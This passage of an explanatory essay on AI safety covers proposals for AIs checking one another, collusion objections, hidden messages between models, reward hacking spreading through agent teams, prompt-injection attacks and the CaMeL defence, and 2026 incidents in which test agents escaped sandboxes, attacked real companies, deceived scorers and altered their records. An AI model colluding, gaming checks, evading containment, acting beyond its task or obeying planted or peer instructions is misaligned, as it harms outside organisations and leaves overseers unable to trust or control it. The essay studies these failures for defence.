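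Drexler gave a more detailed version in January 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in his newsletter *AI Prospects*. He would divide any large task into four jobs. AIs compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised AIs carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, and another group monitors the work and reports to people. Companies already work roughly like this, and Drexler thinks such an arrangement could do everything people want from a superintelligence without anyone building a single AI that does it all. He adds that perfect alignment wouldn't be enough, because malicious or careless people could still build something dangerous.

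### Twenty superintelligences and one humanity

The main objection is that the AIs might collude against the people who rely on them to check one another. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity. They could examine one another's code to work out which promises to believe. People couldn't do this, so they would have no part in the agreement.

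His example is an AI that secretly wants as many staples as possible and has to design molecular machinery. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design for danger. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs.

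The same worry appears on LessWrong's page about the AI safety mindset, which discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Suppose they get two points each if both cooperate and one each if both betray. If only one betrays, the traitor gets three and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get one point each, although they would have got two each by cooperating.

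Two programs that can read each other's code can avoid betraying each other. In the simplest case, each program cooperates only if the other is identical to itself. Two copies therefore cooperate, and neither owner can gain by changing their copy, because the other would then betray it. Researchers have extended this to different programs that prove facts about each other's behaviour. Yudkowsky complains that people who want to set AIs against one another rarely look for such solutions and "just imagine the AIs giving up".

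How much a deal would tempt the AIs depends on what they want. Suppose the checker values approval for an honest report at one point and half the universe at a billion. Collusion is then the better bet if its chance of success is more than one in a billion. But an AI that cares only about finding errors in the design it is checking would not be tempted by half the universe. Yudkowsky's example assumes that the AIs have open-ended ambitions, and Foresight can't safely assume that they won't.

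Foresight now takes collusion seriously. The online text of *Welcome New Players* describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI knew bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found this cryptic, but a second AI understood it and gave advice based on the secret. The experiment shows that AIs can pass hidden messages, but not that they would choose to conspire. The book concedes that future AIs may be able to deceive, collude and make binding commitments in ways people can't match.

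### Drexler's conditions

The longest reply to this objection, which predates Yudkowsky's list, is a section of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. Drexler says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

He accepts that superintelligent AIs might collude in some circumstances, but denies that they must do so in all of them. He therefore lists conditions that help or hinder collusion and ways to arrange the second kind, and he reprinted the list in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*:

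| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | How developers can arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Have several different systems propose answers |
| The plot can survive a defector | One defector ruins the plot | Use several critics, any of which may expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics conflicting jobs |
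| Free communication | Few channels | Connect systems only where the task requires it |
| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions that others can't easily see | Use fixed models that remember nothing between problems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge | Train each system only on what its job requires |

Much of this proposal puts secure architecture to a new use. For example, limiting channels is a form of confinement, and giving each AI only the information its job requires is close to least authority.

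The number of critics can matter more than how good each one is. If each of 20 critics independently had only a 10% chance of exposing a plot, at least one would expose it 88% of the time. An AI considering a plot would have to account for all of them, including any that developers had trained specifically to catch it.

The critic also has to convince people. If it reports hidden code and the designer denies it, somebody has to decide which is right. Checking code that the critic has pointed out is easier than finding it, so a person may be able to confirm a report they couldn't have written. Yudkowsky doubts this would work for the plans that matter most, because he thinks people can't reliably check any plan powerful enough to save the world.

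Drexler calls his arrangements natural and practical, but developers often run many copies of one model and give them a shared record of their work, which creates several of the conditions that make collusion easier. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when supposedly separate OpenAI agents communicated on an unapproved message board.

### McCluskey's middle position

Peter McCluskey responded to the book in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). He thinks the truth is somewhere between Foresight's view and Yudkowsky's, and he finds it scary that he can't tell which is closer. He points out that the Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs will probably have better tools for colluding. They might send each other complex concepts directly, without putting them into words, and agree on a price within seconds. They might also become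 reluctant to make contracts with humans who miss a deadline by five seconds.

In the extreme case, AIs could read one another's code and adopt a single shared goal that gives each of them as much as it could expect to win by fighting. McCluskey thinks this could be hard, because an AI's values may not fit into a formula and it may not be able to tell whether another AI is running the code it has shown. He doubts that AIs of roughly human ability will manage it, but he can't say how long that would delay such an agreement or what people would gain from the delay.

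He also questions how much the rule of voluntary exchange would protect people. Cats have trained humans to feed them and pay for their medical care, but humans also cooperate to have cats neutered, and cats can't join the discussion. Even a peaceful society of AIs would produce waste heat, and enough AIs could make the Earth uncomfortably hot for people. It isn't clear whether the AIs would count this as an involuntary interaction that people had a right to refuse.

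McCluskey thinks each side neglects the danger that worries the other. Foresight worries about inequalities of power like those among humans, while Yudkowsky worries about something closer to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If the gap between AIs and humans is that large, a better balance of power among AIs would do little for humans.

He considers Drexler's conditions the most promising addition to Foresight's plan, and thinks they would impose some burden on developers, but not too much. Someone with a security mindset might happily accept that burden, but he doesn't expect a typical software developer to do so unless many people are worried about collusion. He gives the conditions a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice. So he thinks secure architecture will succeed here only if enough of the people building it also have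 the security mindset.

### Cheating that spreads

Drexler's argument depends on critics that don't all fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, that tested how easily AIs pick up one another's bad behaviour. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test of their code was faulty. Correct code failed it, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

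In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. He traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After that round, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

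Suppose ten critics behaved like these agents. If each independently had a 7% chance of going wrong, all ten would go wrong about three times in a trillion. If all had seen an accepted cheat and each had a 94% chance, all ten would go wrong 54% of the time. Adding critics is a weak safeguard if they copy one another's mistakes.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, which supports Drexler's original remark that AI systems can control AI systems. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected, but its code still showed them how to pass the test.

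Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent in each network that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Several results support Drexler's conditions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so removing most of the memory removed most of the difference. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A mixed team might therefore contain an honest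 reporter, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival model did.

Honest reports also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, where the cheat was already accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

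Each agent cheated to get its own code accepted, without bargaining with the others or promising them anything. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater recommended the trick in the team's chat (53 of 84) as when it didn't (54 of 84). The results show that a group of AIs can fail together without conspiring, although Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

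### Teams that fail to share

Foresight imagines each person having an AI that deals with other people's AIs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something similar with five models and 77 scenarios in which several users had different wishes but depended on one shared resource. In some runs, a single AI coordinated for everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another.

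In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get corrections into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move someone else's appointment and find that person a new one. The scores for two Claude models show how much the teams lost:

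| Setting and measure | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline, share of best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software deadline, share of best possible value | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, both patients booked successfully | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
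| Clinic, both patients booked successfully | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Teams that couldn't talk did even worse on the computing budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams also tended to stall. When Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. An object-capability system could have prevented this by giving each agent control over only its own jobs. But the runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so this restriction might have reduced the total value of the work.

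These results count against the idea that separate agents will find good bargains just because bargains exist. They are weaker evidence against Foresight's full proposal, which relies on property rights and prices. The researchers' agents drew on a common budget. In an agoric system, each researcher would own part of the budget, and someone with an unimportant job could sell their share to someone with an urgent one. Paliskara and colleagues instead improved the computing teams by adding a leader, which moves back towards central control.

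The clinic teams needed only a few extra instructions to coordinate well, such as to act on information from other callers and to finish booking before ending the call. With these, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 92%, better than their coordinators. The agents already had much of the ability they needed to work together, and developers have good commercial reasons to train them to use it. The same ability would also help AIs collude, so agents' failure to share a budget is only limited reassurance that AIs won't divide up the universe.

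## CaMeL: limiting the authority of a language-model agent

AI agents that work for different people have to read one another's messages, and today's agents also read emails, web pages and shared files that strangers can edit. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied secure architecture to this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning".

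### A false address in the meeting notes

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells the paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. Suppose somebody with access to the notes adds an instruction to send Bob's documents to a different address. A human assistant might check with Bob, but a language model receives the request and the notes as one stream of text and may treat the added line as one of its instructions.

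Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by setting the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database never reads the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and concludes that developers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

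### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the assistant into two models. One plans the work and can use tools such as email, but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL keeps this division and has the planning model write a short program. For Bob's document, a simplified version might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
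address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planning model writes this from the user's request and a description of the tools, before anything opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than an AI, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and a list of people who may read them.
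2. It passes the notes to the reading model, which returns a document name and an address. The address must have the form of an email address. Both answers inherit the tags of the notes, because they came from them.
3. It fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before sending the email, it checks a policy. For example, the policy might allow the email only if the user has approved the address in advance. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

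The planted line can make the reading model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, such as deleting the user's files. Willison's original design had no further protection and would have sent the document to the attacker, a flaw he says he learned about from the CaMeL paper. In CaMeL, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes and applies the policy.

An attacker could also change the name of the document so that the assistant fetches the payroll file. A policy that compares the recipient with the file's permitted readers would block this if Bob isn't allowed to see the payroll. If he is allowed, he will get the wrong document, because the policy checks only who may receive a file, not whether it is the one the user wanted to send.

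Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, but they differ from Miller's object capabilities. A CaMeL tag records facts about a piece of data that the interpreter uses to decide what to allow, and the tag itself doesn't give access to anything. The design is closer to Miller's in its use of least authority, since the model most exposed to attackers has no tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

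AgentDojo is a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. Its standard version also has 629 test cases in which an attacker plants text to make the agent do something else. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

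CaMeL also makes an agent more expensive to run, because it uses more tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

Other researchers have confirmed CaMeL's security more consistently than its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL's code to compare it with a rival design, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed because the planning model's program didn't do what the user wanted. At least 17 broke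 a security policy, although the test included no attacks.

The policies account for much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Without the checks, the planted line still can't add steps to the program, but the document can be sent to the wrong address. Any figure for CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on which policies the testers switched on.

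More basically, small models write poor programs. Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Nakayama's alternative allows an action that changes something only if the user's request states everything that determines whom or what the action affects. The model doesn't have to write any security rules. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against this system, and it completed slightly more tasks than CaMeL (29.0% against 27.2%) with 18% as many tokens. But it would refuse to send Bob's document, because the user never gave his address.

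### The assumption CaMeL removes

CaMeL also follows from the security mindset. Amber, the ordinary paranoid in Yudkowsky's dialogue, might train the model to ignore planted text by showing it thousands of examples, then add a second model to look for suspicious text and a third to check the second. Like her seven hidden keys, these defences could fail together, because each is a language model reading text that the attacker wrote.

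The safety story for Amber's assistant includes the assumption that no attacker can write text that the model will obey. Narisetty and colleagues report that defences that rely on this assumption have fared badly against attackers who adapt to them, even when those defences did well in fixed tests. Coral would look for a design that doesn't need the assumption. CaMeL is such a design, because the model that chooses the actions never sees the attacker's text. Hashing the password file similarly made it less important whether a thief could read the file.

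Within weeks of CaMeL's publication, Bruce Schneier's post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) described its language models as untrusted components, surrounded by boundaries that hold even if an attacker compromises a model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns this into a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

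Quintin Pope's objection that a training process isn't an adversary doesn't apply to prompt injection, which has real attackers. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of planted text useless, since attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

In a 2026 test, however, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who ran the test for *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, warn that the result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Anyone who relies on it has to assume that attackers won't invent better attacks.

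Nobody has shown that designs like CaMeL are much better at resisting attackers who adapt, though one small test is encouraging. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of rules, on a weak model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers think this may be because their attack was poor. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

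### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's safety story has its own assumptions. Somebody has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. If the email policy trusts everyone in the company's address book, an attacker who gets into the address book can receive the document. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. (This is Emma Miller of the security firm SentinelAI, not Mark Miller.)

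When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the user must decide. If Bob's address isn't on the approved list, the user sees the same question whether the notes are genuine or malicious. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, the user will approve about 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one, which trains them to approve without reading. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fake email while tired from jet lag.

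CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text may pass the stranger's instructions to the planning model. It protects the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its answers. If a user asks for a summary of a report, text planted in the report can make the summary false, and the user may act on it.

Some information can leak in ways the interpreter doesn't track. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, much as the program in the fortress revealed its password by how long it took to reply. They built a replacement for CaMeL whose interpreter has machine-checked proofs about where information can flow. An agent using it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off.

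Planning in advance is harder when the agent operates an ordinary computer through its screen, because the planner can't know what will appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended ones. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could mislead the reading model about what was on the screen and so influence which branch ran.

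CaMeL's most important gap for AI risk is its limited protection against a misaligned planning model. Its policies mostly concern where data came from, and a misaligned planner doesn't need outside data to cause harm. It could write an accomplice's address into the last line of the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension to CaMeL treats values that the planner writes into the program as trusted, so a check on the address's source would pass. A policy based on the document's permitted readers might still block the email, but only if someone had already written that policy.

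Nikolaou and colleagues came close to testing this with an assistant that responds to computer break-ins. They worded four requests so that Claude Haiku 4.5 would write bad plans, such as disconnecting a computer before confirming that it was the affected one. A simplified version of CaMeL allowed all four plans, but their extension, which checks the order of the steps before running the program, caught them.

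The comparison favours the extension, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. The bad plans also came from users' requests rather than from a misaligned model. But the interpreter receives only the plan, so it would have allowed the same steps from a misaligned planner. The extension would catch such a planner only if it broke a rule that somebody had written in advance. CaMeL can protect the planner from manipulation by third parties, but it does much less to protect the user if the planner itself is misaligned.

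### When agents give each other orders

Foresight's proposal depends on AIs dealing with other AIs, but CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator asked the first agent for information about job applicants from a database, summarised it, and told the second agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send a copy to an outside address.

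The coordinator and the database agent correctly handled the line as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the planted line, in its message to the last agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outside address. Every copy of CaMeL had worked as designed, but each one trusted its user, and the last agent's user was the coordinator.

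The researchers prove, under mild assumptions, that any team with this structure has the same weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to give each message separate fields for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter keep anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with CaMeL's policies switched off:

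| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended to messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Extending CaMeL to messages lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data.

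The remedy works when one organisation runs all the agents. An agent dealing with strangers' agents can't rely on them to put data in the right field, so it would have to treat everything they send as untrusted.

### What companies have built

Microsoft has released the system most similar to CaMeL for general use. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced in May that Microsoft's toolkit for building agents now includes FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before each sensitive action. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model.

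The labels can prevent accidents as well as attacks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. One, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply based on both can go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

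The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels of this kind to GitHub's command-line coding assistant and to the server that connects agents to GitHub.

FIDES is also experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its data as trusted and public. Coral would want the opposite default, since one forgotten label could let an attacker's text through. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change the default.

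*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a different approach by Google, in which the browser's planning model still reads untrusted web pages. A second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, sees a description of each proposed action but not the pages, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. By August 2026, Chrome's auto browse feature included this checker, limits on which sites the agent can use, and human approval for steps such as payments, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026).

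This lets the planner respond to what it finds on a page, which CaMeL's planner can't do. But an attacker can still take over the planner, and the user then depends on the checker, another model that might approve a harmful action because it looks like part of the task. Limits on which sites the agent can use are closer to least authority, although Google first launched a simpler version that didn't distinguish between sites the agent could read and sites it could act on.

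Researchers are also returning to Miller's work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes using capabilities to limit what coding agents can do, cites Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. For now, most of these designs are research prototypes or optional features. Poireault reported in June 2026 that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

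## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

CaMeL guards against strangers' instructions, but in 2026 agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computers without any stranger telling them to. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and had turned off the filters that block hacking in released products so that they could measure the models' full ability. The main protection left for outsiders was the test environments, which were meant to be sealed. Anthropic's environment was open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of theirs.

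### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's tests used an exercise called capture the flag, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

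Anthropic learned of this only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs and found the three break-ins described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

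Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company with the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems leaked a password or key, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security firm's database.

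An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into one. It stopped when it identified the system as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos had already called OpenAI's incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*.

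A designer of secure architecture would agree, and would also ask why the test machines could reach the internet. The exercise needed only a connection to the target machine and one to the model, and confinement would have allowed no others. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models believed, and Anthropic also thinks they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

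Coral, Yudkowsky's fictional security professional, would start with the argument that the tests were safe. It was roughly that the machine couldn't reach the internet and the model would attack only what it could reach, so it would attack only invented companies. The first premise was false, and nothing else supported the conclusion. The models had orders to attack, no list of permitted targets and no filters, so they were harmless only as long as no real target was within reach. Applying the Omni Test would have revealed this in advance, because an agent that searches for a flag wherever it can will hurt somebody if it can reach everything.

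The second assumed safeguard was that a model would notice when it reached a real system and stop. Anthropic's September experiments tested this on Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.

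The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model settled on the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped publishing the package only when told outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of the replays.

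Anthropic therefore withdrew its July explanation. It now blames biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, because most replays of that run continued the attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still concluded that the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", which fits the July account much better than the September one.

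Blaming only the open network would therefore have left Mythos 5's behaviour undiscovered, and that behaviour can cause harm wherever a model has internet access for good reasons. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access for its own hacking tests, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what Mythos 5 did there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unapproved actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

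But after finding the false line, developers still have to work out how to build a model that behaves well without it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A company that relied on this improvement alone would still expect severely harmful actions in many such cases. It could close the network the same afternoon.

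### A message board in a package service

In OpenAI's incident, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI assumed that the agents couldn't communicate with each other or reach the internet. They could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which seemed a small and necessary exception.

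But all the agents shared that service, and it didn't keep their activity separate. It also had its own internet access for fetching packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in the service asking whether others had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. By 26 May, agents had also discovered how to make the service contact the internet for them.

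OpenAI's technical report lists the warnings that followed. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next evening the agents had found new holes and built a new message board.

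METR, which evaluates AI models independently, describes what happened next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

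Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it, and some began to alter the records of their own actions. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

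Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

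METR's figures are approximate. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model (the rest came from an unreleased research model), and METR couldn't rule out that the copies reading the transcripts had misled it. The agents had disguised some of their actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the disguises METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

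### Permission and authority again

The package service is a large-scale example of Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. The agents had no permission to use the internet, but they could reach it through a service that had permission. They could also get the service to use access they lacked, just as Alice had Bob change a file for her. All 1,200 agents could read and write in a single place, which connected about 719,000 pairs of agents, but a table of what each agent could reach directly would have shown no connections between them.

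OpenAI's repairs in early July were ordinary paranoia. Its staff blocked the routes that agents had already used but left the shared service in place. The new board needed only the access required to install a package. An architect following Miller would have given each agent a private, read-only copy of approved packages, hosted without an internet connection.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the sharing mattered so much. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. An average of two would escape if the agents were separate, but if they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell all the others how. A developer could therefore make each agent very reliable on its own and still have many of them escape.

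But a better architecture wouldn't explain why the agents were willing to do this. METR looked at 533 agents already on the board before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, and one of them called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It welcomed the message as authorisation. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in teams of CaMeL agents, which obeyed orders that a fellow agent should not have been giving.

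The architect also has to trust the software that enforces the limits. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. Sealing it off from the internet would have made such flaws less useful, but any replacement might have flaws too.

Someone with the security mindset would focus on the assumption that an agent with an impossible task would give up. The agents' good conduct depended on being able to earn a good score honestly, and many of them could not. OpenAI's training had also taught the research model not to give up. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The attack itself parallels the o3 experiment, in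 which a model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader wanted.

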